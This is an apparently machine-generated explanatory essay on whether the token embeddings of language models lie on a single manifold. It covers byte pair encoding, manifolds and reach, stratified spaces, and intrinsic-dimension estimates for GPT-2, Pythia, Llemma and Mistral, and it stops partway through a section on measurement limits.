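# Do the token embeddings of large language models lie on a single manifold?

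## What are token embeddings, and what is a manifold?

A large language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers learned during training, called the token's embedding. If each embedding is treated as the coordinates of a point, the embeddings of the whole vocabulary form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

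Researchers have mostly assumed that the points in the cloud lie on or near one smooth surface, called a manifold. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on four open models released between 2019 and 2023 (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). For all four, they rejected a version of the assumption that limits how sharply the surface may curve.

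### From text to vectors

Text can be split into units in several ways. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which splits into 36 characters or 7 words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting it into words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves no way to represent a word that was missing from the training text. Current models use units in between, with a vocabulary of common word segments and all the single characters.

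Byte pair encoding is one successful way to find the segments. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it from a data-compression algorithm in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Byte pair encoding starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. In their toy example, the dictionary consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm joins "r" to the end mark, then "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the "r" with its end mark. After these four merges, "lower", which is not in the dictionary, is split into two tokens, "low" and "er". Each merge adds one symbol, so whoever builds the vocabulary sets its size by choosing when to stop.

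GPT-2 uses this scheme. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens includes whole words, such as "playground", and fragments, such as "aunder", which becomes "launder" with an "l" in front.

The embedding matrix has one column for each token. For token number $v$ the model takes column $v$, or $e = W_e[:, v]$ in the notation of Phuong and Hutter, and that is the whole computation: a lookup in a table. The list of tokens is final before training begins, and training adjusts only the numbers in the columns. In GPT-2 a column has 768 entries, so the table holds about 38.6 million numbers. The copy of Mistral 7B that Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, examined has 32,016 tokens with 4,096 entries each, about 131 million numbers. (The release paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), *Mistral 7B*, lists 32,000 tokens, so the tested copy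 has sixteen more.)

A token's embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" has the same vector in "the bank of the river" and in "the bank that lent the money". GPT-style models then add a vector for the token's position in the text, and a stack of layers mixes in information from other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights the model computes from the vectors themselves. The resulting vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. In Mistral 7B, a hidden state draws on a window of 4,096 positions in the layer below, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that its theoretical span grows to about 131,000 tokens over 32 layers. Carbone (2025), in *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*, notes that the vector after the last layer differs for every sentence in which a word appears. A model therefore has one embedding per token but practically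 unlimited hidden states, and evidence about the shape of one set does not automatically apply to the other.

GPT-2's latent space is the set of all possible lists of 768 numbers, and only 50,257 of its points represent tokens. Robinson and colleagues treat those points as samples from a hypothetical continuous shape within the latent space, called the token subspace. ("Subspace" here means any part of a space, as in topology, rather than a flat subspace, as in linear algebra.) Some manifold passes through any finite list of points, and the model stores only a finite list, so the claim that the embeddings lie on a manifold must be made more precise before anyone can test it.

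### Manifolds, dimension and reach

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The surface of a sphere is a manifold because any small enough patch of it is nearly flat. Two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, are enough to locate a point in the patch, so the surface is two-dimensional, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. If we ignore its thickness, a wire is one-dimensional however it bends, because the distance along it is enough to locate a point.

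A manifold is connected if a path within it joins any two of its points. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, because we can cover the path between any two points with small overlapping patches, each of which looks like flat space of some dimension. The invariance of dimension, a classical theorem of topology, rules out a region looking like flat space of two different dimensions, so patches that overlap must have the same dimension. All the patches along the path therefore have the same dimension, and so the manifold has the same dimension at both points.

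Robinson and colleagues rely on this fact when they conclude from varying local dimension that a token subspace is not a manifold. It also implies that if a connected shape is two-dimensional at one point and one-dimensional at another, every path between them passes through at least one point where the shape does not look flat. This need not hold if the shape is disconnected. For example, a sphere and a separate loop of wire, taken together as one shape, have different dimensions but look flat at every point. This shape is not a manifold only because the usual definition requires one dimension for the whole space.

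Mathematicians use the reach to describe how tightly a shape bends, which dimension leaves out. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines the reach as the largest number $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the shape has a unique nearest point on it. A sphere of radius 5 has reach 5, because its centre is equally far from every point of the surface. A flat plane has infinite reach. A wire with a sharp but rounded bend has a reach no larger than the radius of the bend.

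They also quote a formula of the mathematician Herbert Federer, which one can turn round to read

$$\text{reach}(A) = \inf_{a \neq b} \frac{|b-a|^2}{2\, d(b, \text{Tan}_a)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over all pairs of points of the shape $A$, and $d(b, \text{Tan}_a)$ is the distance from $b$ to the tangent line or plane at $a$. On a circle of radius $R$ every pair gives exactly $R$. On a hairpin, two points facing each other across a gap of width $g$ give $g^2/2g = g/2$, so the reach is at most half the gap even if the two limbs are perfectly straight. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) draws on a theorem that these are the only two cases: either a near-contact between two parts of a manifold sets its reach, or a sharp bend does. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) puts the same relation as a bound, with the radius of curvature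 never smaller than the reach. At a true corner, where two straight pieces of wire meet at an angle, the reach falls to zero.

### Where a shape stops looking flat

A singular point is a point with no neighbourhood that looks like flat space. Four kinds matter for token embeddings.

The mildest exception is a boundary. From a point on the edge of a sheet of paper, one can move both ways along the edge but only inwards from it, so the neighbourhood looks like half of a flat disc. Mathematicians call such a space a "manifold with boundary", and it has the same dimension at its edge as in its interior.

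A cusp is a sharp point, like the tip of a thorn. A sphere looks flatter as you zoom in, but the tip of an ideal thorn stays sharp. Requiring smoothness rules out cusps. Without that requirement, the tip would count as an ordinary point, because the thorn's surface could be stretched and pressed flat without tearing.

A shape with a pinch is not a manifold. An example is a chain of sausages whose skin narrows to a single point between two links. Removing that point splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, whereas a flat disc stays in one piece when its centre is removed, so no amount of stretching can turn that neighbourhood into a disc. A change of dimension also prevents a shape from being a manifold. A balloon on a string is two-dimensional on its skin and one-dimensional along the string, and the neighbourhood of the point where they meet resembles neither a flat disc nor a piece of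 a line.

Robinson and colleagues point to possible cusps at the tokens "ember" and "P" in Mistral 7B, and possible pinches at ":" and "ly". They found these by looking at a projection from 4,096 dimensions down to three, which can easily make separate things appear to touch, so the cusps and pinches may not exist in the full space.

The manifold test assumes a manifold without boundary, so in principle a token at an ordinary edge could fail it. A second pair of tests allows a boundary, so a failure there is harder to attribute to an edge. None of the tests can distinguish a singular point from a place where a smooth surface bends more sharply than the assumed reach permits. A token that fails is therefore called irregular, which is a weaker claim than calling it singular.

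The balloon on its string is a stratified space, which is a space assembled from manifolds called strata. The strata may differ in dimension and meet at singular points. The balloon has a two-dimensional stratum (the skin), a one-dimensional one (the string) and a zero-dimensional one (the point where they join). Carbone draws a simpler case, with two curves that cross at a singular point and a separate isolated point. Any manifold is also a stratified space, with a single stratum.

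The tests that allow a boundary use another idea, the fiber bundle, which a very long strip of tape 2 cm wide can illustrate. About 0.8 square centimetres of the tape lie within 0.5 cm of a point on its centre line, and about 3.1 lie within 1 cm. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, as expected on a two-dimensional surface. About 40 square centimetres lie within 10 cm of the point, and about 80 within 20 cm. At this scale, doubling the radius only doubles the area, just as it would double the length on a line. The tape looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from afar, without having any irregular points.

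In bundle terms, the tape's length is the base and its width is the fiber. The general definition requires a smooth map $p$ from the whole space $T$ onto a base $S$, such that the matrix of first derivatives of $p$ has rank $\dim S$ at every point. Locally, $T$ then looks like a piece of the base times a fiber of dimension $\dim T - \dim S$. (This is strictly a fibered manifold, which Robinson and colleagues call a "fiber bundle" for short.) They suggest thinking of the base as signal and the fiber as noise, though data without noise can have the same structure. The fiber must have the same dimension throughout, so tape that becomes a bare thread partway along is not a fiber bundle. The fiber-bundle assumption is weaker than the assumption of a plain manifold, since it allows edges and two scales, but it still does not allow the dimension to change.

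### The manifold hypothesis

In machine learning, the manifold hypothesis says that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Carbone credits it to a 2000 paper by Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites a paper by Roweis and Saul from the same year among the hypothesis's early sources. In 2013, Fefferman and colleagues described two decades of intense work on "manifold learning", the family of methods built on the hypothesis. The hypothesis would have hardly any content without limits like those in their version: a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach, and a maximum average squared distance between the data and the manifold.

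The original case for the manifold hypothesis came from data with a physical cause. A grayscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the same number as a token embedding has in Mistral 7B. But if a set of photographs shows one object, and only the camera angle and the position of the lamp change, a few numbers determine every pixel, so the photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface. Fefferman and colleagues give similar examples, including the sounds of speech, and say the low dimension typically comes from constraints imposed by physical laws. They also mention a study of 3-by-3 image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but were found to lie close to a two-dimensional surface called the Klein bottle.

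Researchers extended the idea from images to language models by analogy. Robinson and colleagues explain that just as most patterns of pixels are not images, most points in the latent space are not near any token. The assumption is also convenient. Many researchers have estimated one dimension for a whole set of word vectors, which only makes sense if the dimension is the same throughout. Standard manifold-learning algorithms don't reveal when the assumption fails because, as Robinson and colleagues observe, they fit a smooth surface to whatever data they receive.

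*A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) says the manifold hypothesis has been the default picture of language-model representations for a decade. The central hypothesis of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) is still that the hidden states at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold, with the token embeddings on the first layer's manifold. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* more cautiously assumes manifolds only within small neighbourhoods, or small unions of them.

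The analogy with images is weakest on continuity, which was the strongest part of the original argument. When a camera turns by half a degree, the photograph changes a little, but a vocabulary has no comparable gradual change. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "Tuesday", and no physical law ties the columns of an embedding matrix together. Training could still arrange the embeddings on a smooth surface, but Robinson and colleagues are right that there is no reason to expect this in advance. We have to measure whether a given model's token embeddings look like samples from one smooth, gently curved surface of a single dimension or from several pieces of different dimension that meet at singular points.

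## Can a finite list of vectors have a shape, and which shapes are in dispute?

A single smooth curve can pass through any finite list of points, including all 50,257 token embeddings of GPT-2. The list is also a zero-dimensional manifold by itself, because every point has a neighbourhood that contains no other token. Both facts would also hold for random vectors. The claim that the embeddings lie on a manifold can therefore be false only if we limit which manifolds count.

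A square grid of 100 by 100 points, spaced one unit apart, fits on both a curve and a flat square. The curve runs back and forth along the rows and is about 10,000 units long. Its reach is at most half a unit because neighbouring strands are one unit apart. A limit of 5,000 units on length, or a minimum reach of one unit, rules out the curve. The square satisfies any minimum reach because it is flat.

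### Bounds that make the hypothesis testable

Fefferman and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper in 2016, turned this idea into a test. The user sets the four limits from the previous section: dimension $d$, volume $V$, reach $\tau$ and average squared distance $\varepsilon$. The data must lie inside a ball of radius 1. The algorithm then reports one of two verdicts:

- A $d$-dimensional manifold exists with volume at most $CV$, reach at least $\tau/C$ and average squared distance at most $C\varepsilon$.
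- No $d$-dimensional manifold exists with volume at most $V/C$, reach at least $C\tau$ and average squared distance at most $\varepsilon/C$.

At least one of these is always true, and the user can make the probability of a wrong report as small as they like. But both can be true at once, and the constant $C$ controls how often that happens. Fefferman and colleagues show that $C$ depends only on $d$, but don't give its value. Suppose $C$ were 10 and the user asked about a reach of 0.1. A positive verdict would then allow a reach as small as 0.01. A negative verdict would exclude only manifolds with a reach of 1 or more, which is almost none, because a manifold without boundary inside a ball of radius 1 can't have a reach above 1. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the test can't be used in practice because the constants are missing.

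Knowing the constants would probably not be enough. The number of data points the test requires is of the order of

$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For a two-dimensional surface of area 1, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 200 billion points. With $d = 10$ and the other values unchanged, it is about $10^{25}$. The bound on the number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with $n$, and in the two-dimensional case it has about 20 trillion digits if we set its unknown constant to 1. These are worst-case guarantees, and a well-behaved data set might need far fewer points, but GPT-2 has only 50,257.

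In 2010, Narayanan and Mitter's *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* showed that the number of samples needed to fit a nearly optimal manifold need not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. The difficulty comes from the dimension of the manifold, not the width of the latent space.

A later paper by Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues, *Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data* (2019), describes an algorithm that constructs a manifold from noisy samples, assuming one exists. The algorithm still needs limits on dimension, volume and reach, and its guarantees still contain unspecified constants. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) works out the guarantee for a related method from 2018. Noise aside, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n / n)^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the manifold's dimension. Halving that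 error on a ten-dimensional manifold therefore takes more than a thousand times as many samples.

A vocabulary's embeddings are the whole population, so there are no more to sample. They are also not independent random draws, since training adjusts the columns of the embedding matrix together. For both reasons, the guarantees are hard to apply to token embeddings. Robinson and colleagues instead built a test that counts a token's neighbours within growing distances, up to a reach they estimate from the data.

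### The candidate shapes

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, split the manifold hypothesis into the claim that the shape has a low dimension and the claim that it is a manifold. They accept the first claim but dispute the second. The two claims need separate evidence because a two-dimensional sheet pinched at a hundred points still has a low dimension but is not a manifold.

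The simplest candidate is one low-dimensional manifold. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) take this view and offer their measurements in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* as support. The view is attractive because smooth, low-dimensional structure would explain how a model can generalise from one token to its neighbours. Jakubowski and colleagues reject the view as a whole but find it easy to imagine local examples, such as a line segment from "cold" through "lukewarm" to "hot", or a circle through the four compass directions.

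Some methods assume that the vectors lie on or near flat pieces. Robinson and colleagues (2024) note that matrix factorisation, a standard way to construct word vectors, treats the tokens as spanning one low-dimensional linear subspace. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses several such subspaces, which can differ in dimension. Each token's vector is a random point in one subspace, plus smaller random noise along all the others. Wang and colleagues call the model idealised, and the studies they cite in its favour mostly concern representations inside trained models rather than the embedding table. In their account, each layer moves the vectors closer to their subspaces, so the embeddings, which come before the first layer, would be the noisiest.

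Jakubowski and colleagues propose a pinched manifold, which is made by choosing finitely many points on an ordinary manifold, sorting them into groups, and gluing each group together into a single point. They argue that a word with several meanings is such a glued point. Their experiments used word vectors that they trained with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, so they did not test the embedding table of a language model.

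Robinson and colleagues argued in 2024 that token embeddings form a stratified space, in which the dimension changes from place to place. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues introduced the fiber bundle as a hypothesis for their test to reject, and they do not claim that real embeddings have this form.

A sceptic can also deny that the tokens sample any continuous shape. Jakubowski and colleagues accept the premise of this objection, that a point cloud by itself is topologically trivial. Like everyone who uses such methods, they assume that an underlying space exists.

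Each candidate makes a prediction about local dimension:

| Shape of the token subspace | Local dimension at most tokens | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One manifold | The same low number | None |
| One linear subspace | The same low number, with no curvature at any scale | None |
| Union of linear subspaces | One number for each subspace | Tokens near a crossing |
| Manifold with glued points | The same low number | Removing a glued point splits its neighbourhood |
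| Stratified space | One number for each stratum | Tokens where strata meet |
| Fiber bundle | A higher number close up and a lower one further away, both the same for every token | None |
| No continuous shape | Zero at very small distances, and no stable number beyond | None |

Dimension alone cannot distinguish all of these shapes. Where $k$ sheets of dimension $d$ meet at a glued point, a small ball around that point contains about $k$ times as much volume as a ball of the same size elsewhere, but doubling the ball's radius still multiplies the volume by $2^d$. A method that estimates dimension from this growth will therefore give $d$ there, as it would on a smooth manifold.

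Subspaces of equal dimension are almost as hard to detect. Linear subspaces all pass through the origin, and if they are otherwise independent they cross only there. In the model of Wang and colleagues, few tokens lie near the origin. With ten-dimensional subspaces, and ignoring noise, a token's typical distance from the origin is about 3.2 units, and fewer than 2 tokens in 10,000 lie within one unit. As with the strip of tape in the previous section, the apparent dimension also depends on scale. At distances well below the size of the noise, the cloud spreads in the directions of all the subspaces together, while at larger distances only the $p_k$ directions of the token's own subspace matter.

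Constant local dimension would therefore support a single manifold, but it would also fit a manifold with some points glued together, or a union of subspaces of equal dimension. Large, abrupt changes in dimension would count against all three and favour a stratified space, provided that the estimator did not produce the changes itself.

### One number for a whole vocabulary

Kataiwa and colleagues measured dimension from the distances between each token and its five nearest neighbours. On a line, the nearest neighbour is usually much closer than the fifth. In a hundred dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so the five distances are almost equal. With $r_i(x)$ as the distance from token $x$ to its $i$-th neighbour and $k = 5$, the Levina–Bickel estimator turns this contrast into a number:

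$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Kataiwa and colleagues then took the harmonic mean over all tokens to get one global figure.

For three older sets of 300-entry word vectors, the estimated dimensions were 24.8 (GloVe), 24.8 (Word2Vec) and 13.2 (FastText). For comparison, the estimate for 100,000 random points spread equally in all 300 directions was 130.3. The correct value for the random points is 300, so the estimator gives values that are far too low at high dimensions, but the gap between 13–25 and 130 still indicates that word vectors have much more structure than random ones.

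They also measured nine models from the Pythia family, which share training data but differ in size. The global figure was between 25 and 37 for the seven models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, then rose to 78 at 6.9 billion and 122 at 12 billion. They tracked models of up to 1.4 billion parameters during training. In these, the figure fell sharply early on and then levelled off, which suggests training creates the low-dimensional structure.

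*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reproduces the published dimension estimates for six Pythia models and finds that most of their growth with model size is an artefact. Each embedding table contains some unusually short vectors. In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary vectors of length $\rho$ that point in unrelated directions are about $1.4\rho$ apart, but a very short vector is only about $\rho$ from either of them. The short vectors therefore become the nearest neighbours of most tokens, all at nearly the same distance, and the estimator returns a high dimension when these distances are nearly equal.

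Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors and measured again:

| Pythia model | Entries per embedding | Global dimension, all tokens | Global dimension, shortest tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 10 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 |

In the four smaller models, removing a random tenth of the vectors instead of the short ones raised the figure slightly, so the fall was not just an effect of having fewer points. Scaling every vector to the same length, without removing any, gave almost the same results as removing the short ones. Quemy describes the corrected figures as flat, which is slightly overstated because they rise from 10 to 17, but the original figures rose much more, from 27 to 122.

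The correction also weakens a practical argument for the global figure. Kataiwa and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding layer of Pythia 410M with LoRA, which restricts the change in a matrix to a chosen number of independent directions. Performance dropped clearly when that number was below about 25, which matched their uncorrected estimate of the dimension. But the corrected estimate is 9.5, so the match was either a coincidence or due to something other than the dimension of the token subspace.

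The best evidence for a single dimension also comes from Quemy, who divided eleven embedding tables into regions of at most 800 tokens and estimated a dimension for each region. The tables included those of GPT-2, four Pythia models, and newer models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the short vectors removed, the median regional estimate was within about 10% of the estimate for the whole table in every model. A vocabulary with a few large strata of very different dimensions would not normally produce such close agreement. But each regional estimate summarises hundreds of tokens, and a median can hide unusual regions, so this method could easily miss small strata or individual singular points.

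A global figure on its own says much less. Suppose that a tenth of the tokens lie on two-dimensional pieces and the rest on pieces of dimension 100. The harmonic mean is

$$\frac{1}{0.1/2 + 0.9/100} \approx 17,$$

the same as the corrected figure for Pythia 12B, although no token in the example has a local dimension anywhere near 17. The harmonic mean is always pulled towards the lowest values, and the arithmetic mean here would be about 90. If local dimensions differ, the global figure describes average crowding around tokens and cannot be read as the dimension of any surface. Robinson and colleagues call global estimators unreliable for this reason. That seems right as a warning about interpretation, though the regional agreement in Quemy's measurements suggests that, for those eleven tables, the average may not be far from typical.

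Kataiwa and colleagues conclude that their low estimates of dimension support the manifold hypothesis, but the estimates are evidence only that the embeddings have low dimension, not that they lie on a manifold. The estimator relies on the assumption that nearby tokens sample a manifold evenly, and it returns a number even if they don't.

Gromov, Borodin and Yerbolova (2023), in *A Language and Its Dimensions*, drew the opposite conclusion from global estimates. They used methods from topological data analysis, and a theorem that relates dimension to the length of the shortest network joining the sample points, to study single words, pairs and triples of words in Russian and English. Their estimates were not whole numbers, so they replaced the term "language manifolds" with "language fractal structures". But fractional estimates are weak evidence for a fractal, because estimates from a finite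 sample are almost never whole numbers, even when the points lie on a perfect sphere, and averaging over pieces of different dimension also produces fractions.

The sceptic who denies any continuous shape can point out that some estimates depend strongly on the number of tokens. Quemy applied a related estimator, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, to random samples of Pythia 160M's tokens. The median estimate was 161 for 1,000 tokens, 78 for 4,000 and 28 for 16,000, against 14 for the full vocabulary. A property of an underlying surface should not fall by a factor of eleven when we look at more of its points. However, Quemy did not remove the short vectors before making these estimates, which may explain part of the fall.

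### Separate pieces of different dimension

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Jakubowski and colleagues call a space a manifold if every point has a neighbourhood that looks like flat space of some dimension $d$, and their wording lets $d$ differ between disconnected pieces. Fefferman and colleagues fix one $d$ for the whole manifold. The sphere with its separate loop of wire is therefore a manifold under the first definition but not the second. Two separate spheres satisfy both, because a manifold need not be connected.

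Robinson and colleagues conclude from changes in local dimension that a token subspace is not a manifold. That conclusion depends on the stricter definition of a manifold. They also report that most of the models they tested contain tokens with zero-dimensional neighbourhoods, and they infer that the token subspace is disconnected. If it is, the changes in dimension would rule out a single surface of fixed dimension but would not show whether any of the pieces meet.

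A finite sample can't fully settle whether two parts of a shape meet. If the points sampled from a balloon and its string are a centimetre apart, the data can't reveal a millimetre gap between the two. Evidence that the parts meet has to come from tokens near the supposed junction, and even that evidence can't rule out a gap smaller than the spacing between those tokens.

The choice of definition also matters less than it seems to, because a thin tube can approximate a wire. If we replace the loop beside the sphere with a hollow tube 0.01 units in radius, every point of the original loop is within 0.01 units of a two-dimensional surface, and the sphere and tube together form a manifold by either definition. The same replacement works where the pieces touch. A string tied to a balloon becomes a narrow tube that widens smoothly into the balloon's skin, and the junction is no longer singular.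 In both cases the new manifold has a reach of at most 0.01, so requiring a minimum reach above that value rules it out. Without a minimum reach, no finite set of embeddings could rule it out.

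## How is the dimension around one token measured, and what has been found?

The candidate shapes would have different patterns of local dimension, so one way to compare them is to estimate the dimension at each token and see how much it varies. Robinson and colleagues did this in 2024 by counting neighbours.

A ball of radius $r$ in flat space of dimension $d$ has volume

$$v = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\, r^d,$$

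where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. Only the exponent of $r$ matters here. If the tokens have the same density everywhere on the token subspace, the number $N(r)$ of tokens within distance $r$ of a given token is proportional to the volume. For some constant $K$,

$$\log N(r) = \log K + d \log r.$$

When the number of tokens within a given radius is plotted against that radius on logarithmic axes, the result is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Suppose 10 tokens lie within one unit of a token and 80 lie within two units. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 8, which is $2^3$, so the dimension is 3. A count of 20 within two units would mean dimension 1, and a count of 40 would mean dimension 2.

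Robinson and colleagues sort the distances from one token to all the others. For the $k$-th nearest token, at distance $r_k$, they plot the point $(\log r_k, \log k)$, then fit a line by least squares, whose slope estimates the dimension. They fit only a middle range of $k$, because very small balls contain too few tokens and very large ones are affected by curvature and include other strata. They admit that the right range depends delicately on the individual curve.

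### Knees, flat stretches and bends

A knee is a point where the slope changes abruptly. Manifolds can produce knees too, so Robinson and colleagues overstated the case when they called a knee a clear sign that the space is not a manifold. The strip of tape from the first section is a manifold with boundary, and it produces a knee where the slope falls from 2 to 1. A smooth wire bent into a hairpin also produces a knee, because the count grows faster once the ball reaches the opposite limb. The 2025 tests deal with these cases by allowing the slope to fall under the fiber-bundle hypothesis and by considering only radii below an estimated reach.

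A flat stretch means that the ball grows without taking in any more tokens. It may indicate a gap between separate pieces.

A gradual bend is what curvature produces. For a small ball on a curved manifold of dimension $n$,

$$v = K r^n\left(1 - \frac{\text{Ric}}{6(n+2)}\, r^2 + \dots\right),$$

where Ric is the scalar curvature. It is positive where a ball has less volume than in flat space, as on a sphere, and negative where a ball has more, as on a saddle. A sphere of radius 1 has $n = 2$ and $\text{Ric} = 2$, so a disc of radius 0.5 drawn on it has about 2% less area than a flat disc. Positive curvature therefore bends the curve downwards and negative curvature bends it upwards. Robinson and colleagues fit the straight line first and estimate Ric from the residual.

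The formula requires distances along the surface, but the distances between tokens are measured in straight lines through the latent space. Robinson and colleagues calculate the effect for two shapes. A circle of radius 1 has no curvature of this kind, but using straight-line distances gives $-3/4$. For a sphere of radius 1, the result is 0 instead of 2. An upward bend in a token's curve is therefore weak evidence that the token subspace itself is negatively curved.

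They also tested the method on random samples from known shapes. The median estimates of dimension were 0.96 to 0.98 for circles, 1.90 to 1.97 for spheres and 1.91 for a flat disc. The method also correctly separated the parts of a shape made of a curve, a disc and a solid ball. Curvature was much harder to estimate. For the flat disc, where the correct value is 0, the middle half of the estimates ran from $-65$ to 117. None of the shapes had more than three dimensions, so these tests don't show how accurate the method is at ten dimensions or at five hundred.

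### The 2024 measurements

Robinson and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model trained for mathematics) and Mistral 7B. They separated numeric tokens (those containing any numeric character) from the rest.

| Model | Tokens | Number | Dimension: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-numeric | 48,563 | 384 | 498 | 566 | −63 |
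| GPT-2 | Numeric | 1,694 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Llemma 7B | Non-numeric | 31,972 | 9.44 | 10.5 | 11.2 | −169 |
| Llemma 7B | Numeric | 44 | 4.92 | 6.84 | 9.07 | −170 |
| Mistral 7B | Non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.14 | 5.64 | 6.07 | −5,036 |
| Mistral 7B | Numeric | 31 | 0.51 | 2.83 | 5.21 | −5,693 |

GPT-2's non-numeric tokens fell into two groups. The low-dimensional group consisted largely of whole words connected with dates and current events, and word fragments became more common as the dimension rose. A 2025 poster by Robinson and colleagues labels three peaks in the distribution of dimensions for GPT-2. Numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions have the lowest dimensions, single English words come next, and the peak at the highest dimension is mostly word fragments.

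From these measurements, Robinson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that all three token subspaces are stratified, with strong negative curvature on every stratum. For GPT-2 they pointed to knees in the curves of "#", "$" and "¢", and for Mistral to a knee in the curve of a typical token. Llemma's curves had no clear knees, and the evidence for it came from a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture designed to keep close neighbours together. On this map, the local dimension changed sharply within what looked like one connected region.

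The t-SNE plot is the weakest part of the argument. t-SNE assigns positions only to the tokens, not to the points between them, so it can't establish whether a continuous shape joins them. Robinson and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a continuous map, and take a connected patch in the plot to suggest a connected piece of the token subspace. The plot also changes somewhat from run to run, as Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, a companion paper with the same figures for GPT-2 and Llemma.

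Dey and colleagues argue more directly that the local dimension is not constant, so the token subspace must be stratified. But estimates vary even on a perfect manifold. On the circle, which has dimension 1, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.03 with straight-line distances. Variation therefore counts against a single dimension only if it is well beyond the estimator's error. The thirtyfold difference between GPT-2's numeric and non-numeric tokens would easily be large enough, provided that 498 is a sound estimate.

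The curvature figures can't be compared between models. Curvature has units of one over length squared, so dividing every embedding by ten would multiply the curvature by a hundred without changing the shape. Mistral's −5,036 may mean only that its vectors are shorter than GPT-2's.

Robinson and colleagues also report that nearly half of the numeric tokens in Llemma and Mistral have dimension 0 and are isolated from all others. The lower quartiles in the table should then be 0, but they are 4.92 and 0.51. Perhaps the quartiles leave out the isolated tokens, though the paper doesn't mention this.

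An isolated token would also normally produce a steep slope, not one near zero. If a token lies ten units from the centre of a cloud that contains all the others and has a radius of half a unit, its distances to them all fall between 9.5 and 10.5. As the count goes from 150 to 32,016, the radius grows by at most 11%, so the average slope is above 50. For a slope of 0.51, the 1,500th neighbour must be about 90 times as far away as the 150th, which means the token sits in a tight clump far from everything else. The token subspace may still be disconnected, but the separate pieces would then be clumps of tokens, not single points.

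Both 2024 papers connect the geometry with arithmetic, arguing that a continuous function will treat GPT-2's numeric tokens as interchangeable because they lie close together. Continuity alone doesn't ensure this, though, since a continuous function can turn small differences in input into large differences in output. Dey and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llemma more than 160,000 mathematical queries, and Llemma answered five times as many correctly. But Llemma has about 56 times as many parameters and was trained for mathematics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

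### How many tokens a high dimension requires

A dimension of 498 would mean that the count grows as the 498th power of the radius. To go from 10 tokens to 1,000, the radius has to grow by a factor of

$$100^{1/498} \approx 1.009,$$

or less than 1%. The token "#" in GPT-2, for which Robinson and colleagues measured a slope of about 53 in 2025, needs about 9% for the same increase. For a numeric token at the median of 15.8 it is 34%.

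A limited number of tokens forces high dimensions into such narrow ranges. Suppose that we want to measure a slope between a small radius $r$ and a large radius $R$, with at least $k$ tokens in the small ball. The large ball then has to contain $k(R/r)^d$ tokens, and it can't contain more than the whole vocabulary of $N$ tokens. So

$$d \le \frac{\log(N/k)}{\log(R/r)}.$$

For GPT-2, with $N = 50{,}257$ and $k = 10$, the limits are as follows.

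| Growth in radius over which the slope is measured | Highest measurable dimension |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.7 |
| Twofold | 12 |
| 10% | 89 |
| 1.7% | about 500 |

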